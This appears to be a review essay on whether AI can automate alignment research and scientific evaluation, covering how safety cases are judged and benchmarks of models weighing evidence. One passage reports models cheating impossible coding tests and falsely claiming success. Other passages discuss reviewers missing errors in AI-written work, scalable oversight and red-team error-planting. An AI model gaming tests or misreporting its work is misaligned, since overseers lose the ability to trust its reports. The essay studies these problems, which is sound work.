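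Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where the difficulty lies, but he is more hopeful because he thinks people can automate empirical research first and use it to improve how they evaluate conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find the flaws.

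He is also aiming for research as good as that of the best human experts, not research beyond human understanding. At least at first, this weakens the objection that people won't be able to follow the arguments.

But a reviewer who could judge a human expert's paper may still misjudge an AI's paper that looks just as good. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be weaker evidence from a suspect clever enough to invent it. Similarly, a careful-looking paper is good evidence of careful work only if its author would have found it hard to make careless work look careful.

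### Judging ideas without new evidence

Readers who replied to Carlsmith online stressed that it is hard to judge an idea without new external evidence. One argued that in ordinary science, a few people with good judgement often work out the answer early from indirect evidence, then gather more direct evidence until everyone else has to agree, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas and the reputations of the people who hold them survive. If alignment research is like philosophy in this respect, reviewers will make mistakes, and we also won't know which reviewers to trust or whose judgements to train a model on.

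Another reader argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. Published figures for how quickly cells reabsorb certain chemical signals in the brain range from roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm the conflicting figures, because the likely problem is a wrong assumption about what one of them measures. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests that the signals leave the gap between cells before cells reabsorb them, other people can probably test that explanation.

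The reader answered that this works only when a model finds something. A person can usually check a missing idea that the model points out, but has nothing to check when the model reports that nothing is missing. This may be the most serious problem for anyone judging a theory, since an idea the model overlooked could be a rival explanation that changes what the results show.

Carlsmith also takes comfort from commercial pressure, since companies need to evaluate AI work in many other fields. A third reader doubted that this would help. An investor could give an AI $100,000 and reward it only if it lawfully turned the money into $1 billion, taking a year to check for wrongdoing before paying. The investor could judge the AI's plans by the money it made, without understanding them. In alignment, it isn't safe to wait for the equivalent result. Carlsmith agreed in the same discussion that the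 difficulty of evaluation is a reason to expect alignment research to be harder to automate than other fields.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise that nobody can measure alignment directly is strongest for future systems. People can observe many failures of current models because, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, these models often state their intentions openly or deceive in obvious ways. Some optimists conclude that developers can learn from these failures, but the lessons would have to carry over to more capable systems, and judging whether they do also relies on a proxy.

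Whether human judgement is systematically flawed is an empirical question, but Bowkis and colleagues support their answer mainly with history. They cite the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, as an idea widely accepted without evidence. This is a little unfair, because the other waves physicists knew of did need a medium. The case is more useful as an example of good physicists knowing a result for years and disagreeing about what it meant. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the aether and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the aether by assuming that objects shrink as they move through it, and Einstein's alternative didn't appear until 1905.

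Their other main example, psychology, fits less well. Many of its best-known problems are findings that failed to replicate, and replication is relatively easy in AI research. One reader of the paper suggested a closer parallel, the pricing of bundled mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. The mathematics was sound, but the estimate was useless once prices fell. All these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

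The evidence that models make errors reviewers won't catch is indirect, since anyone who reports an error has caught it. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Models can therefore appear to succeed when they have failed, but people found these cases easily. The tutoring example is closer to an error that reviewers miss, because Jansen and colleagues published Claude's doubtful verdict as an illustration of their method. But it is only one case, and anyone who compares the result with the claim can see the mismatch.

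Another objection is that people already know AI research contains errors and will discount it. The main harm would then be wasted effort, because a huge number of AI-written papers would change people's minds no more than a much smaller number of human-written ones. This is a reasonable prediction about cautious readers, but discounting every result equally doesn't correct for a flaw the results share. In the five-test example, someone who halved the weight of every pass would still reach 94%, when the right answer is 77%. With ten passes, they would reach 99.6%, when the right answer is 71%.

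### Two possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for tasks that people can't judge well. The first is to train them on related tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill to generalise. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good experiments for revealing whether a model is honest. But the training teaches it only how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict their results perfectly and still be no better at designing such experiments.

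Carlsmith suggests studying generalisation directly. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Good results would give some reason to trust it on the third. One of his readers objected that a model might learn to give answers that look right to people instead of ones that are right. People can't tell the two apart at the levels they can check, so the model could do well at the second level and still fail at the third. The results of Igoe and colleagues are also discouraging, since their classifier's improvement at ranking hypotheses didn't carry over to a new area of biology.

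The second remedy is scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single disputed step that a person can check. Such methods split a task into smaller questions, and Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using them for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Splitting the task also helps only if the smaller questions are easier than the original, which they consider unresolved.

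The other problem is combining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the five-test example, a person could judge each test correctly and still arrive at 99.6% by multiplying the results as if the tests were independent. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods have no good way to handle this dependence.

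They propose testing possible solutions on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and on finished research that is too recent for the models to have seen. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, also using AI, tries to find them. That experiment would show which kinds of error reviewers miss and how serious they are, at least for errors that the first team knew how to plant.

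## Whether models mistake related evidence for support

Models are good at finding passages on the right topic. The four views differ on whether models can tell which of those passages bear on the claim.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks documents into claims, evidence and assumptions and links them. In one demonstration, a researcher enters the claim that a redesigned cancer immunotherapy improves patients' outcomes when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The system searches six papers and returns 16 items as support and 4 as opposition. But 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and the only one from a clinical trial explains why scientists designed the drug, not how patients fared. That trial found no benefit. Tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received both treatments and 36.0% of those who received the existing one alone. Two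 of the four opposing items also don't bear on the claim, because they describe the side effects of the original drug.

It is an error to cite the drug's design rationale as support for the claim, because the rationale is irrelevant to it. Relying on the mouse studies alone would be a different error, because they are relevant but not sufficient. A third error is to accept a whole claim when the evidence supports only part of it, as when a reader accepts that the drug is less toxic and also prolongs life after seeing evidence only about toxicity.

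### Finding the evidence in a full paper

In *Can AI Validate Science?*, Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find a paper's claims and the evidence for them. Four PhD students marked the main claims in 100 AI papers from 2024, along with the passages that support them. The resulting benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, has 346 annotations. The table gives each model's best results.

| Model | Precision on claims | Recall on claims | Precision on evidence | Recall on evidence |
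|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The annotators had not marked most of the passages that the models offered as evidence. Javaji and colleagues found that models often picked out sentences that looked like claims and evidence without checking the logical connection between them. However, the annotators marked fewer than four pieces of evidence per paper on average, and most papers contain more than that. Some of the models' extra passages may be good evidence, in which case the low precision overstates how often they made false links.

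Distance in the text caused errors of both kinds. Models often missed evidence far from its claim, such as a table in the results section that supports a sentence in the introduction. They also linked passages further apart than those the annotators linked. When Claude handled each claim separately, its links spanned 119 sentences on average. Some spanned more than 2,200 sentences. A paper of under 20 pages normally contains fewer than that, so the measurements are probably rough.

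Searching for evidence one claim at a time produced far more claim-evidence pairs. Claude found 639 this way and Llama 659, and the largest increase was more than fourfold. But a paper with ten claims then needs ten separate searches. The method also adds noise, since even if Claude's 639 pairs included all 346 that the annotators marked, nearly half would be extra.

Only Claude consistently picked too few theoretical claims, although Javaji and colleagues say that models in general do so. Theoretical claims made up 7.5% of the annotators' choices, 2.5% to 5.0% of Claude's and 12.0% to 15.6% of Ministral's, depending on the prompt. The difference was clearer for passages that interpret a paper's results, which made up 13.9% of the evidence that people chose and less than 3% of what models chose. For a theoretical claim, such passages often contain the reasoning that connects the result to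 the theory.

### Near misses

All six of those models date from 2024. *SIN-Bench* (2026) tests later ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model receives a paper, a question, an answer and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence is enough to support the answer. Both models rejected every case in which the evidence was easy to dismiss. When the evidence was a near miss, Gemini rejected only 25% of cases and GPT-5 20.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rejected 4.4%.

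Guessing would reject about half of the near misses. The models rejected far fewer, which suggests that plausible evidence misled them, although *SIN-Bench* describes these results as close to chance. The verification task has only 84 items, and its builders made the hard cases deceptive on purpose, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They do suggest that how well a model rejects unrelated evidence is a poor guide to how it handles evidence that is merely related. Models also gave such evidence too much weight in the genetics tests by Igoe and colleagues.

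A correct answer doesn't show that a model found the right evidence. When models had to give both an answer and the relevant evidence, GPT-5 had the best answer score, 0.77 out of 1, but its F1 for finding the evidence was only 0.34. Asking for evidence may still improve answers, since Gemini's answer score rose from 0.69 to 0.73 when it also had to show its evidence.

### When the evidence supports only part of a claim

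Liu and colleagues accept a claim with several parts only if the evidence supports every part. Under this rule, known as the closed-world assumption, missing evidence for any part is enough to reject the claim. A more lenient rule would reject the claim only if the evidence contradicted it.

In one example, the evidence is the entry requirements for a breast cancer trial. The claim is that women with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a primary tumour larger than 2 cm can take part, whatever their ethnic or geographic background. (HER2 is a protein that some breast cancers produce in excess.) A reader can check each part of the claim separately.

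| Part of the claim | Trial requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial is for invasive breast cancer | Confirmed primary invasive breast cancer | Supported |
| The cancer is HER2-positive | Confirmed excess of HER2 | Supported |
| The primary tumour is larger than 2 cm | Larger than 2 cm | Supported |
| Ethnic and geographic background don't matter | Only Japanese women are eligible | Contradicted |

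The claim is false because one of its four parts is wrong. The most prominent parts are right, so a reader who checks only the type of cancer and the size of the tumour will accept it.

A result that supports only part of a claim can still be evidence for the whole claim if nothing contradicts the other parts. Suppose a claim has two independent parts, each with a 50% chance of being true, so the whole claim has a 25% chance. A result that raises the first part to 90% and doesn't affect the second raises the whole claim to 45%. That is about 3.9 decibans of evidence for the claim, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true. A model that labels this result "supports" is right about the direction of the evidence, but the label doesn't mean that the claim is established.

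To test models on such claims, Liu and colleagues started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. GPT-5-mini broke the evidence behind each claim into facts, relations between the facts, and conclusions. It then changed one relation or conclusion, left the facts intact, and wrote a false claim from the result. One of the researchers checked the 685 new claims and kept 583. The table compares these claims with ordinary false claims, whose error is in the most prominent part.

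| Model | Evidence | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims accepted | Compound false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trials | 80.2% | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Tables | 75.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Charts | 55.9% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trials | 75.7% | 8.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tables | 75.0% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Charts | 52.6% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
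| Gemini 3 Flash | Trials | 86.1% | 13.4% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Tables | 87.0% | 11.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Charts | 75.6% | 12.7% | 39.4% |

Every model accepted more of the compound false claims than of the ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Flash accepted at least a quarter of the compound claims. GPT-5.4 accepted far fewer, but partly because it tends to reject claims in general. It also rejected many true claims, including 44% of those about charts. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

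Liu and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant facts but have trouble combining them. Listing the facts separately didn't consistently help, but explaining how they fit together did. The breast cancer example doesn't fit this explanation well, because a single line of the trial record refutes the claim. A model that accepts the claim has overlooked or ignored that line.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In another example, the altered statement is that a method called TVmax achieves the highest accuracy in all three settings of a table. TVmax has the best overall score in the two settings that include it, and the table has no TVmax result for the third. The test's design requires the evidence to contradict the altered statement, but here the evidence is only insufficient to support it.

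### Splitting claims and declining to answer

One possible remedy is to have the model list the parts of a claim and check each one. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash do this under the strict rule, it accepted fewer false claims but also rejected more true ones. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on compound claims had a similar effect.

Some of this trade-off is built into the method. Suppose a model judges each part of a claim correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will accept a true four-part claim 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a true eight-part claim only 66% of the time. It will accept a four-part claim with one false part only about 4% of the time. Splitting therefore protects well against false claims, but the more parts a true claim has, the more likely the model is to reject it. Theoretical claims often have many parts, especially once their auxiliary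 assumptions are included.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system in which a language model divides a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones, and a small entailment model checks each condition against the evidence. The system judges the claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supported only if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise it answers "not enough information". It can also withhold low-confidence verdicts, which Abdaljalil and colleagues report often halves the error rate among the remaining ones.

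The system's basic judgements were poor, though. On SciFact it was right only about 40% of the time, whichever language model split the claims. When the researchers turned off the evidence check, the system always gave its default answer of "not enough information" and scored 100%, so every claim in the test must have had that label. The full system therefore wrongly judged about 60% of the claims to be supported or contradicted, and the test doesn't show whether it can recognise real support.

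On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 35% with the splitting step and 55% without it. The system's confidence score depends on whichever critical condition gives the clearest result, so one obvious condition can make the score high even when the others are in doubt. A safer score would depend on the most doubtful critical condition.

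### Checking whether a source supports a citation

Checking citations is a practical test of the same judgement, because a real paper on the right topic may still not support the sentence that cites it. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first has GPT-5.4 compare the sentence with the cited paper's abstract. If the abstract doesn't settle the question, the system retrieves two passages from the full text for GPT-4 to judge.

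On SCitance, a dataset of citation sentences, the system scored 86.7 in micro-F1, which here is the percentage of correct verdicts. It judged 61 of the 91 test cases from the abstract and got 57 right. It used the full text for the other 30 and got 22 right. GPT-4 scored 82.2 using the abstracts alone, so the two-step system got only about four more cases right.

How the system chose passages may have mattered more. It correctly judged whether a sentence was supported 83.3% of the time when a model picked the passages, and 88.9% of the time when software picked the passages closest in meaning to the sentence. Sadeghi and colleagues suspect that the model chose passages that seemed relevant but weren't strong evidence. If so, the model clearly mistook related evidence for support, but the gap between the two results is only about five sentences.

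Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 when it had to choose only between support and contradiction, and 81.1 when some abstracts didn't settle the question. This weakness also affects judgements of direction. More detailed labels would help to show what goes wrong. *HNR-DAC* (2026) describes a citation task with separate labels for sources that support a claim, sources that the claim overstates, sources that are only on the same topic, and irrelevant sources. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) studies medical answers, and its grading instructions distinguish claims that exaggerate a point in the quoted source from claims that add a point the source doesn't mention. An exaggerated claim may need only weaker wording, while an added point needs another source.

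False claims that cite real studies are harder for models to judge. The main experiment in *Beyond Verdicts* tested models on 84 such claims, all about health. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 labelled 74.6% of the claims incorrect, Qwen3-32B 73.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 44.6%. With short instructions, GPT-5 labelled only 32.5% incorrect. The remaining answers include "not enough information" and failures to respond, so they don't all mean that the model judged the claim correct. Every claim was false, so the experiment can't measure how often the models would reject sound claims.

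### What experts consider beyond the link

Vink and colleagues interviewed four professionals (a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist) while showing them GroundWork. All four recognised the kind of reasoning it displays, but the interviews showed that knowing whether a source supports a claim isn't enough to decide how much weight to give the source.

The lawyer weighs a ruling by its date and the level of the court, and a Supreme Court decision can outweigh any number of lower-court rulings. The immunologist doesn't treat papers without peer review as established evidence, and checks findings against the original paper. The analyst worries about combining material from different years, such as a recent text with a diagram from 2019.

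Many of these considerations affect the likelihood ratio, just as a laboratory's record of contaminated samples does. A model that only counts supporting and opposing passages misses them, as the 16-to-4 count in the immunotherapy example shows.

That example also assumes that a benefit in mice will carry over to patients, which none of the six papers states. A model has to infer this assumption from the argument, since matching sentences won't find it, and then judge whether it holds. GroundWork displays the assumption as a separate item that the user can question, which is probably more useful than another supporting passage. But the interviews don't show that the software leads to better conclusions. They were one-hour guided demonstrations with people the researchers found through their own networks.

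### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments tests models on closely matched results for theoretical claims. To do so, experts could take a result that bears on a theory and write a second version, changing only the detail that makes it relevant. For the theory that more diverse roles make tutoring software more engaging, one study would vary the roles of a fixed number of simulated characters, while the other would vary the number of characters and keep the roles fixed. The software, vocabulary, sample size and effect size would be the same in both. Experts would first agree on how much each result should count, since the second might still be weak evidence.

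A model would then give its probability for the theory before and after reading one version, without seeing the other. If the probability moved by a similar amount for both versions, the model would be responding mainly to the topic, as the second view predicts. If it moved by about the right amount each time, the first view would hold for theoretical claims as well as for specific ones. Researchers could test the third view by training a model on matched pairs from one field and testing it on another. They could test the fourth by giving the model's written judgements to expert reviewers and counting how many of its errors the reviewers catch.

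## Whether models get the direction right

A model can correctly judge that a result is relevant to a claim and still get its direction wrong, in one of four ways. Suppose a trial finds that vitamin A supplements raise blood iron levels. A model that reports a fall has reversed the finding, and a model that concludes that iron raises vitamin A levels has reversed cause and effect. If the trial had found no significant difference, a model that reported a rise would have mistaken a null result for an effect. If some trials had found a rise and others a fall, or if no trial had measured iron, a model that reported a rise would have chosen a direction without enough evidence.

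Reversing a finding is a larger error than seeing support where there is none. If the trial provides 6 decibans of evidence for a claim, someone who starts at 50% should move to 80%. A reader who reverses the finding moves to 20% instead, an error of 12 decibans. A reader who treats an uninformative result as equally strong support moves to 80% when they should have stayed at 50%, an error of 6 decibans. Igoe and colleagues found that models' updates have the right sign on average, but an average doesn't show how often individual updates go the wrong way.

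### Reading a single trial

Research on this task goes back to *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), which introduced the Evidence Inference dataset. Doctors read reports of trials and answered more than 10,000 questions about whether a treatment, compared with an alternative, raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. They also marked the passages that justified each answer. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) made the dataset 25% larger.

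*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) turns 6,962 of these findings into pairs of claims that differ only in direction, as in the vitamin A example, so a model can't tell which claim is true without information about the finding. Null results have no clear opposite, so a test made only of such pairs can't show whether a model can identify them.

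Windisch's experiment with altered abstracts showed that current models rarely reverse a result that an abstract states plainly. Spin can still make a null result look like a benefit. Getting the direction right is harder when the result appears only in a table or deep in the paper.

*Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies* (2025) presents CochraneForest, a test of this harder task with 725 questions about what a particular study found. The questions come from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteers assess medical evidence. For every comparison, at least two studies reached different conclusions, so knowing whether a treatment generally works isn't enough. Access to the papers through the best search method raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 59.5% to 64.1%.

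One reason may be that models looked for the answer in sentences rather than in the numbers. *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) had models extract the numbers and used a formula to reach the conclusion. For an outcome such as infection, the formula divides the rate in the treated group by the rate in the comparison group and calculates a 95% confidence interval for this risk ratio. If the interval includes 1, the study is inconclusive. The table applies the formula to invented trials with 100 people in each group.

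| Infections, treated group | Infections, comparison group | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.31 to 1.16 | Inconclusive |
| 12 | 28 | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.79 | Fewer infections |
| 28 | 12 | 2.33 | 1.26 to 4.32 | More infections |

If the first row is correct, a model that misreads 20 as 28 mistakes a null result for an effect. If the second row is correct, a model that swaps the two groups reverses the finding.

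Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 60.2% of the time when it judged from retrieved passages and 69.7% when it extracted numbers for the formula. Training it to extract the numbers raised the second figure to 81.6%, about the same as a model nearly 58 times its size without that training. The trained model got every number right in 42.2% of cases, but only 24% of its extraction errors changed the conclusion, because many misreadings leave the interval on the same side of 1.

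Applying the formula still requires someone to judge which outcomes are good. Pronesti and colleagues state that an interval entirely above 1 favours the treatment, which is correct for recoveries but backwards for infections or deaths. The accuracy figures also combine reversals with null results that the model read as effects, so we can't tell which error is more common.

Newer models extract the numbers well without special training. In *AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted trial data with about 83% accuracy. Clinical experts reached 45.8% working by hand and 90.2% when correcting the model's output. The 45.8% figure is surprisingly low, given that the correct answers came from Cochrane reviewers. Only four experts and four students took part, so the study is better evidence that the model helps than that it outperforms a careful reviewer.

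### Null results and uncertain ones

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the trials behind 284 conclusions from Cochrane reviews. The models had to choose one of five answers: the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect was uncertain, or the data were insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviews 62.4% of the time. Across all models, accuracy was highest when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat lower for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and lowest for "uncertain". The models tended to choose a more definite answer that sounded plausible.

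DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every trial on its own supported the review's answer, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies. However, they used DeepSeek V3 to judge whether each trial supported that answer, so the 41% includes cases where the model misread the trials. A review can also reach a conclusion that none of its trials supports alone, since several small trials may show an effect only when combined.

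GPT-5 had more trouble with missing evidence in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025). The right answer to 1,054 of the questions was "no evidence", and GPT-5 gave that answer to only 37% of them. Only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct. These figures imply that it gave the answer about 1,300 times, more often than it should have, so it was willing to say that evidence was lacking but judged poorly when to say so.

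The direction is hard to judge partly because "no significant difference" can mean different things. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) says the most dangerous error in reading trials is to treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no effect. It recommends comparing the confidence interval with the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

For example, suppose a drug is worth taking only if it lowers blood pressure by at least 5 points. A small trial estimates a drop of 5 points, with an interval from a drop of 12 to a rise of 2. A larger trial estimates no change, with an interval from a drop of 1 to a rise of 1. Neither result is statistically significant. But the small trial's result is about 2.7 times as likely if the drug lowers pressure by 5 points as if it does nothing, so it is weak evidence for the drug. The larger trial almost rules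 out a drop that large.

A model that labels both trials "no difference" misses this, and the usual tests wouldn't catch the mistake. Polzak and colleagues' annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", so a model that gave the more careful answer could be marked wrong.

### Which variable is the cause

A correlation looks the same whichever variable is the cause, so a reader has to work out the causal direction from the study's design. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment, so the outcome can't have caused it. Tests based on such trials therefore can't show whether a model confuses cause and effect.

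The closest evidence comes from *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026), which reports that models confuse the roles of variables even when a heading such as "predictor" identifies them. A predictor isn't necessarily a cause, so this is only indirect evidence of causal reversals. Some tests of AI reviewers use papers with planted errors of direction, such as the reversed trends in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026).

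### Taking a side when the evidence is mixed

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether models take a side when they have been told not to. Xu chose 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims that annotators had checked against evidence from the web. The annotators had labelled 150 of the chosen claims as having conflicting evidence, 35 as not having enough evidence, 50 as supported and 50 as refuted.

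The models received the evidence the annotators had collected, so they didn't have to search for it. The prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It listed four situations that call for the label, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples, all labeled "conflicting".

A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, deciding by majority vote, still judged 28 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%) to be either supported or refuted. One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

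Xu then tested four newer models individually. The table shows how often each one took a side on claims labeled "conflicting" or "not enough evidence" in the dataset.

| Model | Conflicting, full prompt | Conflicting, labels explained in one clause each | Conflicting, after listing the evidence | Not enough evidence, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
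| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 38.9% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

Mistral Small 4 has the lowest rate with the full prompt, but it isn't the best judge. It was right about only 68% of the supported and refuted claims, and it called 18% of them conflicting.

Xu describes the panel's error rates for conflicting and insufficient evidence as comparable, at 18.7% and 17.1%, and concludes that models underuse both labels. But GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 44 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence and only 3 of 35 with insufficient evidence, a difference that chance does not easily explain. In a second test, three of the four models did worse when evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted. However, Xu made the conflicting cases in that test by joining Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit,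 so some of them may be updates, where the later version is right.

The two errors also need different remedies. A better search might find the missing evidence, but it can't help a model that already has the evidence on both sides.

### What the remedies left

The wording of the prompt made the biggest difference. When Xu replaced the detailed instructions with a short explanation of each label, all four models treated about 60% of the conflicting claims as one-sided. But the share of one-sided claims they wrongly called conflicting fell by 2 to 15 percentage points. An intermediate version kept the definition of "conflicting" and the warning but dropped the examples and the list of situations. GPT-5.6 Terra did as well with this version as with the full prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 did nearly as well, but the two open models did much worse.

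Majority voting sometimes hid a correct answer. Xu had complete votes for 27 of the panel's errors. In 14, all three models took the same side. In the other 13, two models outvoted a third that had declined to take a side.

Xu tried several stricter rules for the panel. One let a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict, and another withheld any verdict with average confidence below 0.90. A third had a separate model split the claim into parts and block the verdict if the evidence on any part was mixed.

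| Rule | Took a side on the 150 conflicting claims | Right about the 100 one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 28 | 78 |
| Any vote for "conflicting" decides | 15 | 67 |
| Average confidence of at least 0.90 | 16 | 65 |
| Separate check for mixed evidence | 15 | 65 |
| Separate check and confidence of at least 0.90 | 9 | 56 |

Every rule discarded about one correct verdict for each error it prevented. Confidence was a poor filter because the panel's average confidence was nearly as high when it wrongly took a side (0.90) as when it rightly took one (0.93). The face-mask verdict would have passed every threshold Xu tried.

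This trade-off would be worse in ordinary use, because most claims aren't conflicting. The part of AVeriTeC that Xu mainly drew on contains 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. At the rates in the table, letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict would prevent about 3 errors there and lose about 47 correct verdicts. That might still be worthwhile if a person reviews the withheld claims, but not if the aim is to save people's time.

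Three of the four newer models did better when asked to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting, which raised that error rate from 9% to 20%. Only gpt-oss-120b improved on conflicting claims without doing worse on one-sided ones.

### How far to trust the labels

All these rates are accurate only if the dataset's labels are right, which is doubtful for the "conflicting" ones. Xu began an independent check in which two people labelled the same 20 claims under written rules. They agreed on only 10. One marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common. Xu didn't finish the check and doesn't claim that people have confirmed any of the error rates.

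Experts also disagree on simpler judgements of this kind. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had two experts judge whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or did not support statements by AI agents. The experts agreed 69% of the time. Some apparent model errors may therefore be reasonable readings that differ from the annotator's.

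The set-up may also make the models look worse than they are. Xu turned off or minimised the newer models' reasoning, leaving them to explain each verdict in one to three sentences. Two hosting services running gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt also gave different verdicts on 22% of claims.

Finally, these are general claims, not scientific theories. One is that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, and another is that waving the British flag will lead to arrest. Scientific theories usually have some evidence against them, so a model that followed Xu's prompt strictly would label most of them conflicting, which would be little help in deciding which to believe.

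### Failures to see and failures to act

When models read single trials, many of their errors seem to come from missing the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by more than 20 points once it had learned to find the right numbers and the conclusion was calculated from them with a formula.

At least two of the models sometimes took one side on mixed evidence even though they could recognise both sides when asked. In a fresh session, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They wrongly reported conflict in only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. The other two models failed Xu's preset check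 because they recognised barely half of the conflicts they had reported earlier.

The fresh question directs a model's attention to conflict, so the answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the conflict while reaching its original verdict. The lists of evidence are a more direct test. When GPT-5.6 Terra took a side after making a list, it had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* similarly finds that the strength of clinical evidence can be read from models' internal activity, even though the grades they state don't reflect it.

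So about two thirds of these two models' errors on conflicting claims look like failures to act on evidence they could see, though that description may be too harsh. A reader can see both sides and reasonably decide that one is much stronger. If the evidence for a claim is worth 3 decibans and the independent evidence against it is worth 10, the total is −7, and "refutes" is a fair summary. Many doctors would probably say the same about face masks and hypoxia. On that claim, the panel broke the rules of the task but may not have misjudged the evidence.

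Xu's experiment can't distinguish a model that ignored the weaker side from one that considered it and found it unconvincing, because both give the same label. For a theoretical claim, it would be more useful to ask a model how strong the evidence is on each side, then check whether its overall verdict follows from those two answers.

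## Whether claims grow when models summarise and combine studies

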